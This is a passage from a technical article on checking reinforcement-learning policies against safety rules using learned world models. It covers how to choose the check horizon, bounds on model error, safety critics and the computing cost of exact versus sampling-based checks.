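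The proof also assumes that the distribution after several steps is close enough to normal that everything beyond its mean and variance can be ignored. Goodall and Belardinelli found this roughly true in most of their environments, but small departures from normality matter when the permitted risk is tiny. Suppose the final position is normally distributed, except that in 1% of runs the standard deviation is three times as large. Suppose also that, under a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, the probability of landing beyond the edge of the safe region is 0.00001, the step-wise risk in most of their experiments. The true probability would be about 0.0007, or 70 times as much.

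Ensembles are easier to apply to large neural models. The user trains several networks from different random starting weights and treats their disagreement as a sign of missing data. Goodall and Belardinelli list ensembles among the models that earlier shields have used. A cautious user can run the whole check in each network and keep the highest violation fraction. An ensemble can give useful warnings, but it provides no bound by itself, because the networks learn from the same data. If those data contain no example of a dangerous action going wrong, every network may predict that the action is harmless.

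Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez replace the continuous environment with a finite one. An encoder maps each state to a short binary code, with some bits reserved for the labels so that these are always correct. The method also trains a simplified copy of the policy, called a distilled policy, that acts on the codes. An exact model checker can then analyse the finite model. The method estimates the one-step error with a stated confidence, as an average over the states that the distilled policy visits in the long run. If this average error is L and the discount factor is γ, the difference in behaviour, leaving rewards aside, is at most roughly γL/(1 − γ).

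The guarantee covers only the distilled policy, so a user who deploys the original network can't rely on it. It also holds only on average over states. For two states that share a code, the corresponding bound grows as the policy visits them less often, and dangerous states are often rare.

The published errors are far too large for a safety check. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) reports values of L between 0.13 and 0.65 on five standard control tasks, with γ = 0.99. Even the smallest value gives a bound of 13 on the difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1. A bound of 0.01 would need an L of about 0.0001. The paper's failure probabilities, such as 0.03 for balancing a pole and 0.07 for landing a spacecraft, may well be close to the truth, but the bound is too loose to confirm this.

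### When the dynamics are known

Most of these problems disappear if the user has the true dynamics. In deep statistical model checking, which Gros and colleagues applied to Racetrack, α is zero and only sampling error remains. A user with a trustworthy simulator has little reason to check the policy in a learned model, except perhaps for speed.

If the dynamics are known, it is even possible to avoid sampling. Bacci and Parker's MOSAIC algorithm (2020) groups continuous states into regions and works out which regions the network's actions can lead to. It then uses probabilistic model checking to bound the failure probability over a finite horizon for whole regions of starting states at once. Delgrange and colleagues point out that MOSAIC needs access to the policy network, a deterministic environment and a formal description of how likely actions are to fail. In Racetrack, for example, actions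 can fail because the road is slippery.

A hand-built simulator needs the same validation as a learned model, because its dynamics don't automatically count as known. Badithela and colleagues matched their simulator's cameras, table and robot to the real ones and still got a correlation near zero in one experiment.

### Warning signs

A policy trained inside the world model is the most worrying case, because training rewards it for finding the model's mistakes. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the old policy almost never enters one region of the environment. The model assigns a reward of 20 to part of that region, where the true reward is negative, so the best policy in the model goes straight there. The training loss is low despite this error, because the region has almost no effect on it.

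This can happen even if the model's errors average out to zero. Suppose ten routes all have a true violation probability of 2%, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A policy that picks the route with the lowest estimate will appear to have a risk of about 1.2% on average. This bias affects any DreamerV3 policy that is checked in the model it trained in. A second world model, trained on data that was not used to choose the policy, gives a less biased estimate. If the violation fraction is much higher in the second model, the policy has probably exploited the first.

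A shortage of violations in the training data is another warning sign. It helps to count them by cause, since a model can't learn about missed deadlines from 200 collisions. It also helps to hold out some recorded violations from training and run the model from ten steps before each one. If the predicted risk is no higher than the model's average over all starting points, the model probably hasn't learned what leads to a violation.

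A rollout can also go wrong because its latent starting state is incorrect. If that state encodes five remaining steps as 25, the rollout gives the wrong answer however accurate the dynamics are. To test for this, the user can train a small classifier to predict the automaton state from the latent state, then compare its predictions with the true automaton state on new episodes.

Retraining the policy can make an adequate latent state inadequate. In another example from Delgrange and colleagues, the encoder merges two states because the old policy does almost equally well in both. A new action earns 2 in the common state and loses 2/ε in the other, which occurs with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, a policy that takes this action gains 2 nine times out of ten and loses 20 the rest of the time, so it loses 0.2 on average. It can't take the action only in the common state, because it receives the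 same latent state in both.

Even a small change to a policy can make an earlier test of the model invalid. If each action becomes at most 1.1 times as likely in any state, a particular sequence of 30 actions can still become about 17 times as likely (1.1³⁰). A model error that the old policy encountered in 0.1% of runs could then affect 1.7% of them. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a delivery robot that trains mainly in one warehouse corridor and later finds a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it was trained without data on the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has collected data on it.

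## Choosing the horizon

A pass covers only the next H steps. If a policy passes with H = 50 and θ = δ = 0.01, the user may conclude that, from the tested starting pair of environment state and automaton state, this frozen policy breaks the requirement within the next 50 steps with probability at most 0.01. The check passes a policy whose true risk is above 0.01 at most 1% of the time, provided the model's one-step error is at most α.

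The pass doesn't bound the risk from step 51 onward. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this limit with a robot that looks two cells ahead in a grid. It can avoid a vat of acid beside its path, but it can't tell that a conveyor belt leads to a second vat further on. When the robot steps onto the belt, its p_2 is 0, although it is certain to fall in. The pass doesn't give a rate per step either, because the whole risk of 0.01 may fall on the fiftieth step.

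### Why longer horizons are stricter

A run that has broken the requirement by step H has also broken it by step H + 1, since the automaton never leaves the violation state. Therefore p_H ≤ p_{H+1}, and as H grows, p_H rises towards p_∞, the probability that the policy ever breaks the requirement. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* uses the same fact about the probability of reaching a set of states within H steps, which rises with H towards the probability of ever reaching them.

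If p_50 is at most θ, so is p_H for every shorter horizon H, and if p_50 is above θ, so is p_H for every longer one. The acceptance rule follows the same pattern when the user applies it to a single set of rollouts, because both the violation count and the allowance Hα grow with H. Results from two separate sets can disagree by chance. These comparisons also require the same policy at every horizon. A network that takes the number of remaining steps as an input, and acts differently when that number is larger, is in effect a different policy at each horizon.

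The diver rule contains two time limits, and raising them has opposite effects. Raising H from 50 to 60 makes the check stricter because the policy has more steps in which to miss a deadline, while raising the deadline from 30 to 40 steps makes it more lenient because the submarine has more time to surface.

For a requirement like "reach the goal by step H", the direction reverses. A run that has arrived by step H has also arrived by every later step, so a pass carries over to longer horizons and a failure to shorter ones. The model error still grows with H, however. Suppose the policy must reach the goal with probability 0.95, and it does so with probability 0.97 by step 50 and 0.98 by step 200. With α = 0.0002, and ignoring sampling error, the guaranteed probability is 0.96 at H = 50 but only 0.94 at H = 200. The check at H = 200 fails, but the pass at H = 50 is enough to show that the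 policy meets the requirement at H = 200 too.

The probability that a run reaches the goal by step H and breaks no rule up to step H is not monotone in H. It can rise while more runs are reaching the goal and fall later as violations accumulate.

### The shortest useful horizon

If a violation takes at least d steps from the starting pair, p_H is 0 for every H below d, so every policy passes. At the moment of a pick-up, the diver automaton is in w₃₀ and d is 30. A 20-step check made then passes both a policy that surfaces at once and one that never surfaces. Neither more rollouts nor a better model would change this. From *idle*, d is 31, and from w₅ it is 5.

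A horizon equal to the minimum is barely useful. From *idle*, a 31-step check catches a missed deadline only if the pick-up happens on the first step. With H = 50, the check covers the deadlines of all pick-ups in the first 20 steps.

The distance in the automaton also leaves out physical delays. The automaton for "never collide" has two states, and the violation is one transition away. But a car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 5 seconds and 75 metres to stop. If a wall is 70 metres ahead, a crash is certain, but under full braking it happens only after about 3.7 seconds. At ten steps per second, a 30-step check gives a violation probability of 0, and a 38-step check gives 1. H = 50 is enough for any wall at this speed, because an unavoidable crash happens within the 5 seconds the car needs to stop.

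### The longest horizon the model allows

The acceptance rule p_up + Hα ≤ θ also gives an upper limit:

H ≤ (θ − p_up) / α.

For example, 1,000 rollouts without a violation give p_up = 0.0046 at 99% confidence. With θ = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the limit is 54 steps.

| H | Sampling bound p_up | Model error Hα | Certified bound on p_H | Result at θ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0046 | 0.0005 | 0.0051 | pass |
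| 10 | 0.0046 | 0.0010 | 0.0056 | pass |
| 30 | 0.0046 | 0.0030 | 0.0076 | pass |
| 50 | 0.0046 | 0.0050 | 0.0096 | pass |
| 100 | 0.0046 | 0.0100 | 0.0146 | fail |

The table assumes that no rollout contains a violation at any of these horizons. If a single rollout violates the requirement at step 40, the certified bound rises from 0.0085 at H = 39 to 0.0106 at H = 40, so the limit drops from 54 steps to 39.

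Drawing 10,000 clean rollouts raises the limit from 54 to 95 steps, but no number of rollouts can raise it above 100, because the model error alone reaches the threshold at that point. Halving α doubles the limit.

The upper limit on the horizon can be below the lower limit, and then no horizon gives a useful result. With α = 0.0004, for example, the upper limit is at most 25 steps however many rollouts the user draws, but a diver check from *idle* needs at least 31. The user then needs a more accurate model or a larger θ.

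### Does some finite horizon reveal every risk?

To draw conclusions about the whole future, the user has to infer p_∞ from p_H. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) do this by assuming that there is a finite horizon H* such that whenever the probability of an eventual violation is at least θ, the probability of a violation within H* steps is also at least θ. A risk below θ at H* then implies that p_∞ is below θ too. They justify the assumption with two examples in which one mistake soon leads to an unavoidable violation. A car that has passed its minimum stopping distance must crash within a bounded time, and a submarine that fails to resurface runs out of oxygen within a finite time.

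A policy may instead have a small, constant chance of a violation at every step. If that chance is 0.0001, p_H is 1 − 0.9999^H, which is about 0.005 at H = 50 and first reaches 0.01 at H = 101, although the policy is certain to fail eventually. The assumption holds, with H* = 101, but a user who stops at 50 steps would pass a policy that has a 93% chance of a violation within a 27,000-step Seaquest episode.

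A hazard of h per step takes about θ/h steps to reach the threshold, and the model supports at most θ/α steps. The model therefore supports a horizon of H* only if h is larger than α. With α = 0.0001, no check in the learned model can rule out the hazard in this example.

For a fixed policy and a finite number of states, a suitable H* nearly always exists. From every state, p_H converges to p_∞, so if p_∞ is above θ, p_H must pass θ after finitely many steps. H* is the longest such time over all states. The exception is a risk that approaches θ without ever reaching it. Suppose that at each step a system stays in a state called *wait* with probability 0.5, breaks the requirement with probability 0.005, and otherwise becomes permanently safe. Then

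p_H = 0.01 · (1 − 0.5^H),

which tends to 0.01 but stays below it at every finite horizon. With θ = 0.01, no H* exists. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* excludes this case by assuming that the true probability never equals the threshold.

The exact tie does little harm, because the eventual risk doesn't exceed θ. A near tie in a slow system is a bigger practical problem. If the system stays in *wait* with probability 0.999 per step and the eventual risk is 0.0101, the cumulative risk takes 4,613 steps to reach 0.01.

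Training also makes H* hard to choose, because the policy keeps changing and one H* has to work for every version. A version that takes a fatal action with probability one in a million per step needs an H* of 10,051. As the policy improves and this probability shrinks, the required H* grows without limit.

If a policy faces at least some fixed positive hazard at every step, its p_∞ is 1, so a limit on eventual risk is the wrong requirement. A better requirement limits the risk over a definite period, such as an episode of T steps, and a check with H = T can test it without the assumption.

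Goodall and Belardinelli add that raising H beyond H* doesn't affect any guarantees and only adds computation. This is true when the dynamics are known. In a learned model, a longer horizon also lowers the permitted one-step error, so a model that was accurate enough for the shorter horizon may no longer be.

### Horizons in published experiments

Goodall and Belardinelli suggest three ways of choosing H. The user can raise it until the policy reaches the desired safety probability, rely on knowledge of the environment, or take the maximum distance from the automaton's initial state to its accepting state. Their own settings are short compared with the episodes:

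| Environment | Episode length T | H | H as a share of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming (keep a data buffer from running empty) | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| Bridge Crossing, two versions (avoid lava on a slippery grid) | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Colour Bomb (9 × 9 grid with coloured cells) | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Colour Bomb V2 (15 × 15 grid) | 250 | 9 or 12 | 3.6% or 4.8% |
| Mini Pacman | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Safety Gym (steer a simulated vehicle past hazards) | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
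| Seaquest | 27,000 | 30 or 50 | 0.1% or 0.2% |

The last two rows use DreamerV3, and the others use tables.

The automaton distance explains some of these horizons. In Colour Bomb, an agent that enters a B cell must stay for one more step, so the shortest violation takes two steps, and H is 2. The rule with a ten-step deadline in Colour Bomb V2 has H = 12. But the rules that only forbid certain states have a distance of 1, and their horizons range from 2 to 30. Those horizons presumably came from knowledge of the environment or from trial and error.

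Media Streaming is small enough to test the choice of horizon by hand. At each step, a packet leaves the buffer with probability 0.7. The "fast" action adds a packet with probability 0.9 and the "slow" action with probability 0.1. If arrivals and departures are independent, even the fast action lowers the buffer level with probability 0.07 and raises it with probability 0.27. If the buffer starts with four packets and the policy always chooses "fast", the probability that the buffer runs empty is about 0.00009 within 5 steps and about 0.0042 within 40.

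The permitted risk for the whole episode is 0.04. If the user divides it equally among the 40 steps, θ is 0.001. (Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a more flexible division, which would give a different threshold.) At this threshold, the check at H = 5 passes easily although the risk over a full episode is more than four times the threshold, so H* = 5 is too short for this policy and threshold. With unlimited time, the buffer will empty from any level, because a long enough series of unlucky steps eventually occurs. From a full buffer this would take billions of steps on average, so the H* that satisfies the assumption is far too long to use.

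The DreamerV3 settings have the opposite problem, because their horizons are long for the model. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 both train their policies on rollouts of only 15 steps. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* explains that longer rollouts in DreamerV2 would compound model errors and probably harm the policy. The 2026 diver check simulates 50 steps with DreamerV3, and only a comparison with real runs at H = 50 can show whether the model is still accurate over that many steps.

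### Covering a longer period in windows

A user who needs a statement about N steps can divide them into K windows of H steps. Suppose the violation probability within a window is at most θ_w from every product state in which a window can start. By the union bound, the probability of a violation in at least one window is at most K·θ_w. The automaton state has to carry over from one window to the next, or the analysis will miss deadlines that span two windows.

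The condition on starting states is hard to meet, because a car may pass a 50-step check on an empty road and then begin the next window 10 metres from a wall. With a tabular model, the user can compute the violation probability from every product state and take the largest. If the model is neural, the user can run a new check at the start of each window, but needs a safe fallback in case a check fails.

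The union bound also becomes weak over long periods. A Seaquest episode contains 540 windows of 50 steps, so with θ_w = 0.01 the bound is 5.4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Dividing a total risk of 0.01 equally among the windows leaves about 0.0000185 for each. Certifying that level takes about 249,000 clean rollouts per window, even with a perfect model.

K windows require the same model accuracy as a single check over N steps, because each window needs an allowance of Hα for model error and the total is Nα in both cases. In practice, a window can start from a newly observed state, so errors in the simulated state don't carry over from one window to the next. The worst-case bound does not account for this advantage.

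### Adding a learned safety critic

A safety critic is a network that predicts the penalty for future violations from a given state. The user simulates H steps, and the critic estimates what happens afterwards. In 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli simulated 15 steps and used critics to extend the check to 30. In the conveyor belt example, a critic can learn that the belt is dangerous, so the robot avoids it while still looking only two cells ahead.

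The calculation is simplest if the critic predicts a probability. Let v̂(x) be its estimate of the chance of a violation in the N − H steps after a rollout ends in state x. A rollout scores 1 if it contains a violation and v̂(x) otherwise, and the average score estimates p_N. If the critic's estimate is always within κ of the true probability, the average differs from p_N by at most Hα + κ, apart from sampling error. A full N-step rollout would have a model error of up to Nα, so the critic improves the bound only if κ is less than (N − H)α. With α = 0.0001, a critic that extends rollouts from 15 steps to 30 must be accurate to within 0.0015 to improve the bound. One that extends them from 15 steps to 1,000 can be off by almost 0.1, but an error that large would far exceed a threshold of 0.01.

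Goodall and Belardinelli train their critics on rollouts in the world model, so the critics learn to predict the model's future costs. The model's errors can therefore enter through the training data, even though the critics avoid longer rollouts and the paper presents them as a way to look further ahead without accumulating errors. Even a critic that predicts the model's costs perfectly gives no better error bound than simulating all N steps.

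The 2023 check can also underestimate risk because of how it uses the prediction. It adds the critic's value to the simulated costs and compares the total with the usual cut-off, which is γ²⁹·C for a 30-step look-ahead. With γ = 0.997, the discount factor in the 2026 experiments, this is about 0.917·C. But the critic predicts an average over possible futures. Suppose a rollout with no violation ends in a state from which the next step is a violation with probability 0.9, and all other continuations are safe. A perfect critic gives this state a value of 0.9·C, which is below the cut-off, so the rollout counts as safe. If every rollout ends in such a state, the estimated risk is 0 and the true risk is 0.9. Averaging probabilities avoids this error. The 2026 algorithm still has an optional critic with a similar cut-off.

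The 2023 method also trains two critics and uses the lower value, to prevent overestimates that would make the shield too cautious. For a safety check, underestimating the risk is more dangerous, so the higher value would be better.

### Ending in a permanently safe state

A check can cover all later steps if the system ends up somewhere it will remain safe. Goodall and Belardinelli's Gaussian-process shield uses this idea by giving its backup controller N steps to bring the system into a set that the system never leaves.

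The choice of N does not affect their safety proof. A larger N makes the shield less restrictive, because the backup controller has more time to reach the set, but the computation takes longer. Similarly, "reach the goal by step H" becomes easier to satisfy as H grows. The method needs the backup controller and its set in advance, but not an H*. The guarantee for later steps depends on the backup controller taking over, so it doesn't show that the neural policy would be safe on its own.

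### Sampling without a fixed horizon

Permanently safe states also allow statistical checks of requirements with no time limit. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* tests a property and its negation together while the horizon grows. For a fixed policy, let r_H be the probability that a run has reached a permanently safe state by step H. Then

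p_H ≤ p_∞ ≤ 1 − r_H,

and the gap between the two bounds can only shrink as H grows. The check rejects the policy once p_H is reliably above θ and accepts it once 1 − r_H is reliably below θ. In the first *wait* example, 1 − r_H is 0.018 at H = 7. With θ = 0.02, seven steps are enough to accept the policy, apart from sampling error.

The method requires a finite state space and knowledge of which transitions are possible, because the user has to recognise permanently safe states. Because it uses many horizons, δ has to be divided among them. The paper suggests giving horizon h a share of (1 − λ)λ^(h−1), with λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, horizon 20 receives about a millionth of δ, but by Hoeffding's inequality it needs only 3.6 times as many samples as it would with all of δ. In the paper's experiments, every answer was correct, and the average final horizon ranged from 1 to 627 steps.

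*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* gives a sampling algorithm that needs less knowledge of the system: an upper limit on the number of states, a lower limit on the smallest non-zero transition probability, and a list of the available actions. If there are 20 states and every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.1, a violation that is possible happens within 20 steps with probability at least 0.1²⁰. This makes a guarantee possible in principle, but a horizon based on this worst case alone would be about 10²² steps. The algorithm also has to detect groups of states in which a run can stay forever, because these can prevent its upper bound from converging to the true value.

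None of these methods transfers easily to a learned model. In the two-state chain from the discussion of model error, p_∞ is 0 in one system and 1 in the other, however small α is. An unbounded check therefore needs the right set of possible transitions as well as accurate probabilities. A table of visit frequencies leaves out transitions that the agent never experienced. DreamerV3 tends to allow transitions that the real system does not, because it mixes a 1% uniform distribution into its latent predictions. This keeps every value of the random part possible, so a simulated run may never become permanently safe. With a neural world model, a finite horizon is probably the only defensible choice.

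### A procedure for choosing H

1. Decide which period matters, such as the rest of the episode or the time until a person can intervene. Call its length N.
2. Find the lower limit. Count the steps to a violation from each automaton state in which a check may start, and allow for physical delays such as braking.
3. Calculate the upper limit from θ, α and the planned number of rollouts, assuming no violations. If it lies below the lower limit, improve the model or reconsider θ first.
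4. Draw one set of rollouts to the longest horizon of interest, and record the step of the first violation in each. This one set gives an estimate for every shorter horizon.
5. Plot the observed fraction of violations against H. Add the certified bound p_up + Hα and a line at θ.
6. Choose the longest horizon, up to N, at which the certified bound is no higher than θ. Make sure that it exceeds the lower limit.
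7. Compare the model with real runs at that horizon, and report H together with the result.

The plot below shows an invented result for the diver rule, with 10,000 rollouts from *idle*, α = 0.00005 and 99% confidence. No rollouts violate the rule up to step 30, but 12 have done so by step 40, 31 by step 50, 60 by step 60 and 88 by step 70. An "o" marks the observed fraction and an "x" the certified bound, both rounded to the nearest 0.001.

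```
0.015 |                                         x
0.014 |
0.013 |
0.012 |
0.011 |                                   x
0.010 |- - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - θ
0.009 |                                         o
0.008 |
0.007 |                             x
0.006 |                                   o
0.005 |
0.004 |                       x
0.003 |                             o
0.002 |                 x
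0.001 |     x     x           o
0.000 |     o     o     o
      +-----+-----+-----+-----+-----+-----+-----+
           10    20    30    40    50    60    70   H
```

The policy passes at H = 50 and fails at H = 60. A user who looked only at the observed fractions would have accepted it at H = 70.

The user can choose H after seeing the results without the stricter δ that such a choice would normally require. Let H₀ be the shortest horizon at which the true risk exceeds θ. The user makes a mistake only by choosing H₀ or a longer horizon. Since a set of rollouts that passes at a longer horizon also passes at H₀, this can happen only if the check at H₀ passes wrongly, which has probability at most δ. The argument requires a single set of rollouts whose size the user fixed in advance. To quote all seven certified bounds from the plot together, the user should divide δ by seven.

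The curve is still rising at H = 70, by about 0.0003 per step. At that rate, a violation is almost certain within a 27,000-step episode, so the pass at H = 50 is no reason to trust the policy for a whole game. A curve that levels off may mean that most of the risk came from the starting situation, but it doesn't prove that the danger is over. For example, if a robot's battery always fails at step 400, its p_H is 0 up to step 399, and a plot that ends at step 70 doesn't show the failure.

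## What a check costs in computing time

A longer horizon also takes more computing time. Checking one starting state with m rollouts of H steps takes at most

m · H policy evaluations + m · H model evaluations + m · H automaton updates.

If the policy and the model are neural networks, they take up nearly all of the computing time, because an automaton update is just a table lookup. The DreamerV3 experiments use 512 rollouts per check, so one check simulates 15,360 steps at H = 30 and 25,600 at H = 50. A shield that checks every decision at H = 50 would simulate about 690 million steps in a full Seaquest episode.

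### Total work and waiting time

The total work is proportional to both the number of rollouts, m, and the horizon, H, but m hardly affects the waiting time as long as all the rollouts fit on the graphics processor (GPU) together. Rollouts are independent, so the GPU can advance all 512 by one step at the same time. The steps within a rollout have to run in order, because each starts from the result of the last, so the wait is H times the duration of one batched step. Extra hardware allows more rollouts to run in parallel, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps that have to run in order.

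Calls to the policy network need to be batched. Gros and colleagues measured 1 to 4 milliseconds per call for their Racetrack networks, which have only two hidden layers of 64 neurons. At that speed, making 15,360 calls one after another would take 15 to 61 seconds per decision, not including the time to run the world model.

A real-time system must also finish each check before the next action is due. An Atari console shows 60 frames per second, and each action in the Seaquest experiments lasts four frames, so an agent playing at normal speed has 67 milliseconds per decision. That leaves 2.2 milliseconds for each batched step at H = 30 and 1.3 milliseconds at H = 50. During training, the game can be paused until the check finishes, which isn't possible with a moving robot.

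Memory is rarely a problem for sampling. The latent state in the Seaquest model consists of about 2,000 numbers, so 512 current states take up about 4 megabytes. An implementation can also skip the part of DreamerV3 that reconstructs images, because the rollouts don't need it.

### The cost of exact checking

Exact bounded checking makes H passes over the transitions of the product chain, and building that chain takes one policy evaluation per product state. Exact checking requires no extra work for higher precision, whereas halving the margin of error in sampling quadruples the work. Doubling the number of states doubles the work of exact checking if each state keeps the same number of successors, but has no direct effect on sampling.

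A user also has to repeat the sampling for each starting state, so mapping the risk takes much more computing time than checking one state. Gros and colleagues checked every cell of their Racetrack maps as a starting position, and their whole scalability study took 158,377 hours of processor time, or about 18 years.

### Measured speeds in small environments

Goodall and Belardinelli timed both methods in four tabular environments, with a check at every decision. The speeds below are in frames (environment steps) per second. In the "no check" column, the agent looks up a risk it has computed in advance or learned.

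| Environment | States | H | No check | Exact | Sampling (m = 10,000) | Exact ÷ sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 20 | 5 | 2,600 | 1,300 | 90 | 14 |
| Bridge Crossing | 400 | 4 | 2,200 | 1,000 | 80 | 12.5 |
| 15 × 15 grid, ten-step rule | 225 (4,950 with the automaton) | 12 | 2,000 | 525 | 60 | 9 |
| Mini Pacman | 8,124 | 20 | 2,600 | 250 | 27 | 9 |

Sampling was 9 to 14 times slower and also less precise. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 0.016 at 99% confidence for 10,000 rollouts.

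The frame rates include everything else the agent does, so subtracting the time per frame in the "no check" column gives a rough figure for the check alone. In Media Streaming, exact checking takes 0.4 milliseconds and sampling takes 11, about 28 times as long. In Mini Pacman, they take 3.6 and 37 milliseconds, so sampling takes about 10 times as long. Exact checking has a smaller relative advantage in the larger environment, but the horizons also differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size.

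The comparison depends heavily on m, the number of rollouts. If sampling time were proportional to m, 512 rollouts in Mini Pacman would take about 2 milliseconds, less than the exact check takes, though fixed overheads would probably reduce that gain. Goodall and Belardinelli list a tolerance of 0.0005 and δ = 0.0001 for their tabular experiments. With these values, the sample-size formula in their proof requires about 79 million rollouts per decision, although the experiments used 8,124. At the measured speed, 79 million rollouts in Mini Pacman would take nearly five minutes.

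### When sampling becomes the cheaper method

If exact checking in a larger version of Mini Pacman slowed down in proportion to the number of states, while sampling with 10,000 rollouts stayed as fast, the two would take the same time at roughly 80,000 states. This extrapolates from only one row of the table, but many environments have far more states than that.

In the Racetrack study, Gros and colleagues enlarged a map by dividing each cell into smaller ones, until the decision process had almost 150 million states. The number of sampled runs per starting cell barely increased, and the time per cell grew only linearly with the map size. The time grew mainly because the car needed more steps to reach the goal.

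Policy quality had a larger effect on the number of runs. Gros and colleagues used a method that draws more runs when the outcomes vary more. Barely trained networks crashed almost every time and well-trained ones almost never did, so both were quick to check. Partly trained networks took the longest.

Exact checking in a continuous state space requires first grouping the states into finitely many regions. Pixel-based models have a similar problem. In the Seaquest model, for example, the random part of the latent state allows about 10⁴⁸ combinations, far too many to list, and the recurrent part is continuous.

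### Slower training

Goodall and Belardinelli report that training the DreamerV3 version takes roughly twice as long as training unmodified DreamerV3. They found the same slowdown for their 2023 method. On a machine with two data-centre GPUs, a Seaquest run took between 8 hours and a day, depending on model size.

A twofold slowdown is small considering that the agent simulates thousands of steps before every action. One reason is that DreamerV3 already requires a lot of computation without the checks. Each update of its policy runs a 15-step rollout from each state in 16 sequences of 64, which adds up to 15,360 simulated steps, as many as one check at H = 30. Training also computes gradients, which a check does not. The checks account for only part of the slowdown, because both shielding methods also train a second, safe policy.

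The same kind of check slows a learner by a much larger factor when the learner itself needs less computation. In the runtime table, sampling made the tabular agents 28 to 96 times slower than agents without a check at each step.

### Building only the states that the policy reaches

An exact tool can leave out states that the policy never reaches. COOL-MC builds its chain without these states and then passes the chain to the model checker Storm.

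The saving depends on the policy. A deterministic policy adds one action per state, and a stochastic policy adds every action with a probability above zero. Gross and Spieker compared the two cases by checking the same stochastic policies twice, once with all their actions and once with only the most likely action in each state.

| Environment and question | Actions included | States | Transitions | Seconds | Probability |
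|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross the road safely | most likely | 123 | 340 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| | all | 496 | 2,000 | 11 | 0.7 |
| Crazy Climber: get hit by a falling object | most likely | 8,192 | 32,768 | 146 | 0 |
| | all | 40,960 | 270,336 | 1,313 | 1 |
| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | most likely | 625 | 8,698 | 1.5 | 0.84 |
| | all | 15,625 | 892,165 | 1,325 | 0.84 |

The shortcut is fast but unsafe. In Crazy Climber, it predicts that the player never gets hit, but under the actual policy the player is certain to be hit, because a policy that keeps playing will eventually take even unlikely actions.

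Building the chain took nearly all of the time, and the final computation took a negligible amount. Storm could build and check the whole Avoidance environment without a policy, with 1.5 million transitions, in 2 seconds, although that check answers a different question: the highest collision probability that any policy could cause. The repeated exchange between the policy and the model builder is therefore probably the slow part. Because the chain is the same for H = 50 and H = 500, the longer horizon adds very little time for an exact tool of this kind, whereas sampling would take up to ten times as long.

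The method becomes impractical when the reachable chain is too large to build or store. With one action per state, COOL-MC took between 2 and 20 milliseconds per state in the table above. At that rate, a chain of 150 million states would take between four days and five weeks. Gross also says that the numbers of states and transitions limit the method, and the largest model in that 2026 paper has 16,496 states.

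A precomputed table avoids repeated checks. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that calculates the risk of every state-action pair once before training. At run time the shield only looks up the stored value, and the user can change the threshold without recomputing the risks. The stored risk assumes the best possible behaviour after the action, so it remains valid when the policy changes, but it shows only that a safe continuation exists, which the policy may not follow. The library needs a formal model of the environment, though the model can leave out everything irrelevant to safety. Pranger and Könighofer note that the library is still restricted to small state spaces because it lists every state explicitly.

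### Ways to save time, and their side effects

**Ending rollouts early.** A rollout can safely stop at its first violation, but this saves little for a good policy. If 1% of rollouts contain a violation, it saves less than 1% of the steps. The automaton allows a larger saving, because a rollout can also stop once it has too few steps left to reach the violation state. In the diver rule, a violation is at least 31 steps away from *idle*. With H = 50, any rollout that is in *idle* at step 20 can stop there and count as clean, which saves 60% of its steps. This requires the real automaton, since a cost head doesn't output how many steps away a violation is.

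Exact tools can use the same idea. In one of Gross's environments, a taxi must complete two jobs and never carry a passenger when low on fuel. Storm builds 8,560 states if it stops exploring only when the second job is done, and 6,880 if it also stops wherever the taxi breaks the fuel rule.

On a GPU, ending some rollouts early may not shorten the wait, because the batch runs until its last rollout finishes. The whole batch can stop once there are more violations than permitted, but the user then doesn't get an unbiased estimate of the violation probability.

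**Stopping the sampling early.** A sequential test reduces m when the result is clear, and the model checker that Gros and colleagues extended includes one. But running it one rollout at a time can take longer than running a fixed-size test in parallel. The sequential test described earlier rejects a policy with a violation probability of 0.1 after about 30 rollouts on average, while the comparable fixed-size test needs 1,157. At H = 50, 30 rollouts in a row take up to 1,500 consecutive steps, but the 1,157 rollouts take only 50 if they all run in parallel. A good compromise is to draw batches of, say, 128 rollouts and apply the sequential test after each batch. The error guarantee still holds, and a policy this bad is almost always rejected after the first batch.

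After the agent acts, the checker can keep any old rollouts that predicted the state it reached and extend them by one step. In Racetrack an action takes effect with probability 0.8, so when it does, about 410 of 512 rollouts remain usable. Extending those and replacing the other 102 takes about 3,500 simulated steps at H = 30, instead of 15,360. This doesn't shorten the wait, because the new rollouts still need all 30 steps.

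Reusing rollouts can also bias the check. If the agent acted because the previous check passed, the old rollouts come from a set with few violations, so they tend to contain fewer violations than fresh ones, and the stated δ no longer applies exactly. Rollouts can rarely be reused in a latent world model, because a simulated state almost never matches the next real one.

Checking several requirements on the same rollouts is a safer kind of reuse. Each additional requirement needs its own automaton but no further evaluations of the policy or the world model. The user should divide δ among the requirements.

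Checking only every fifth decision cuts the computation by 80%. If the policy is frozen and the horizon H is at least 5, each pass covers the steps until the next check. But if a shield checks one proposed action followed by a backup policy, a pass doesn't cover the next four proposed actions.

A better option may be to use the automaton's state to decide when to check. For the diver rule, the shield could skip every check while no countdown is running. But the submarine might then pick up a diver where it can't surface within 30 steps, which a check before the pick-up could have prevented.

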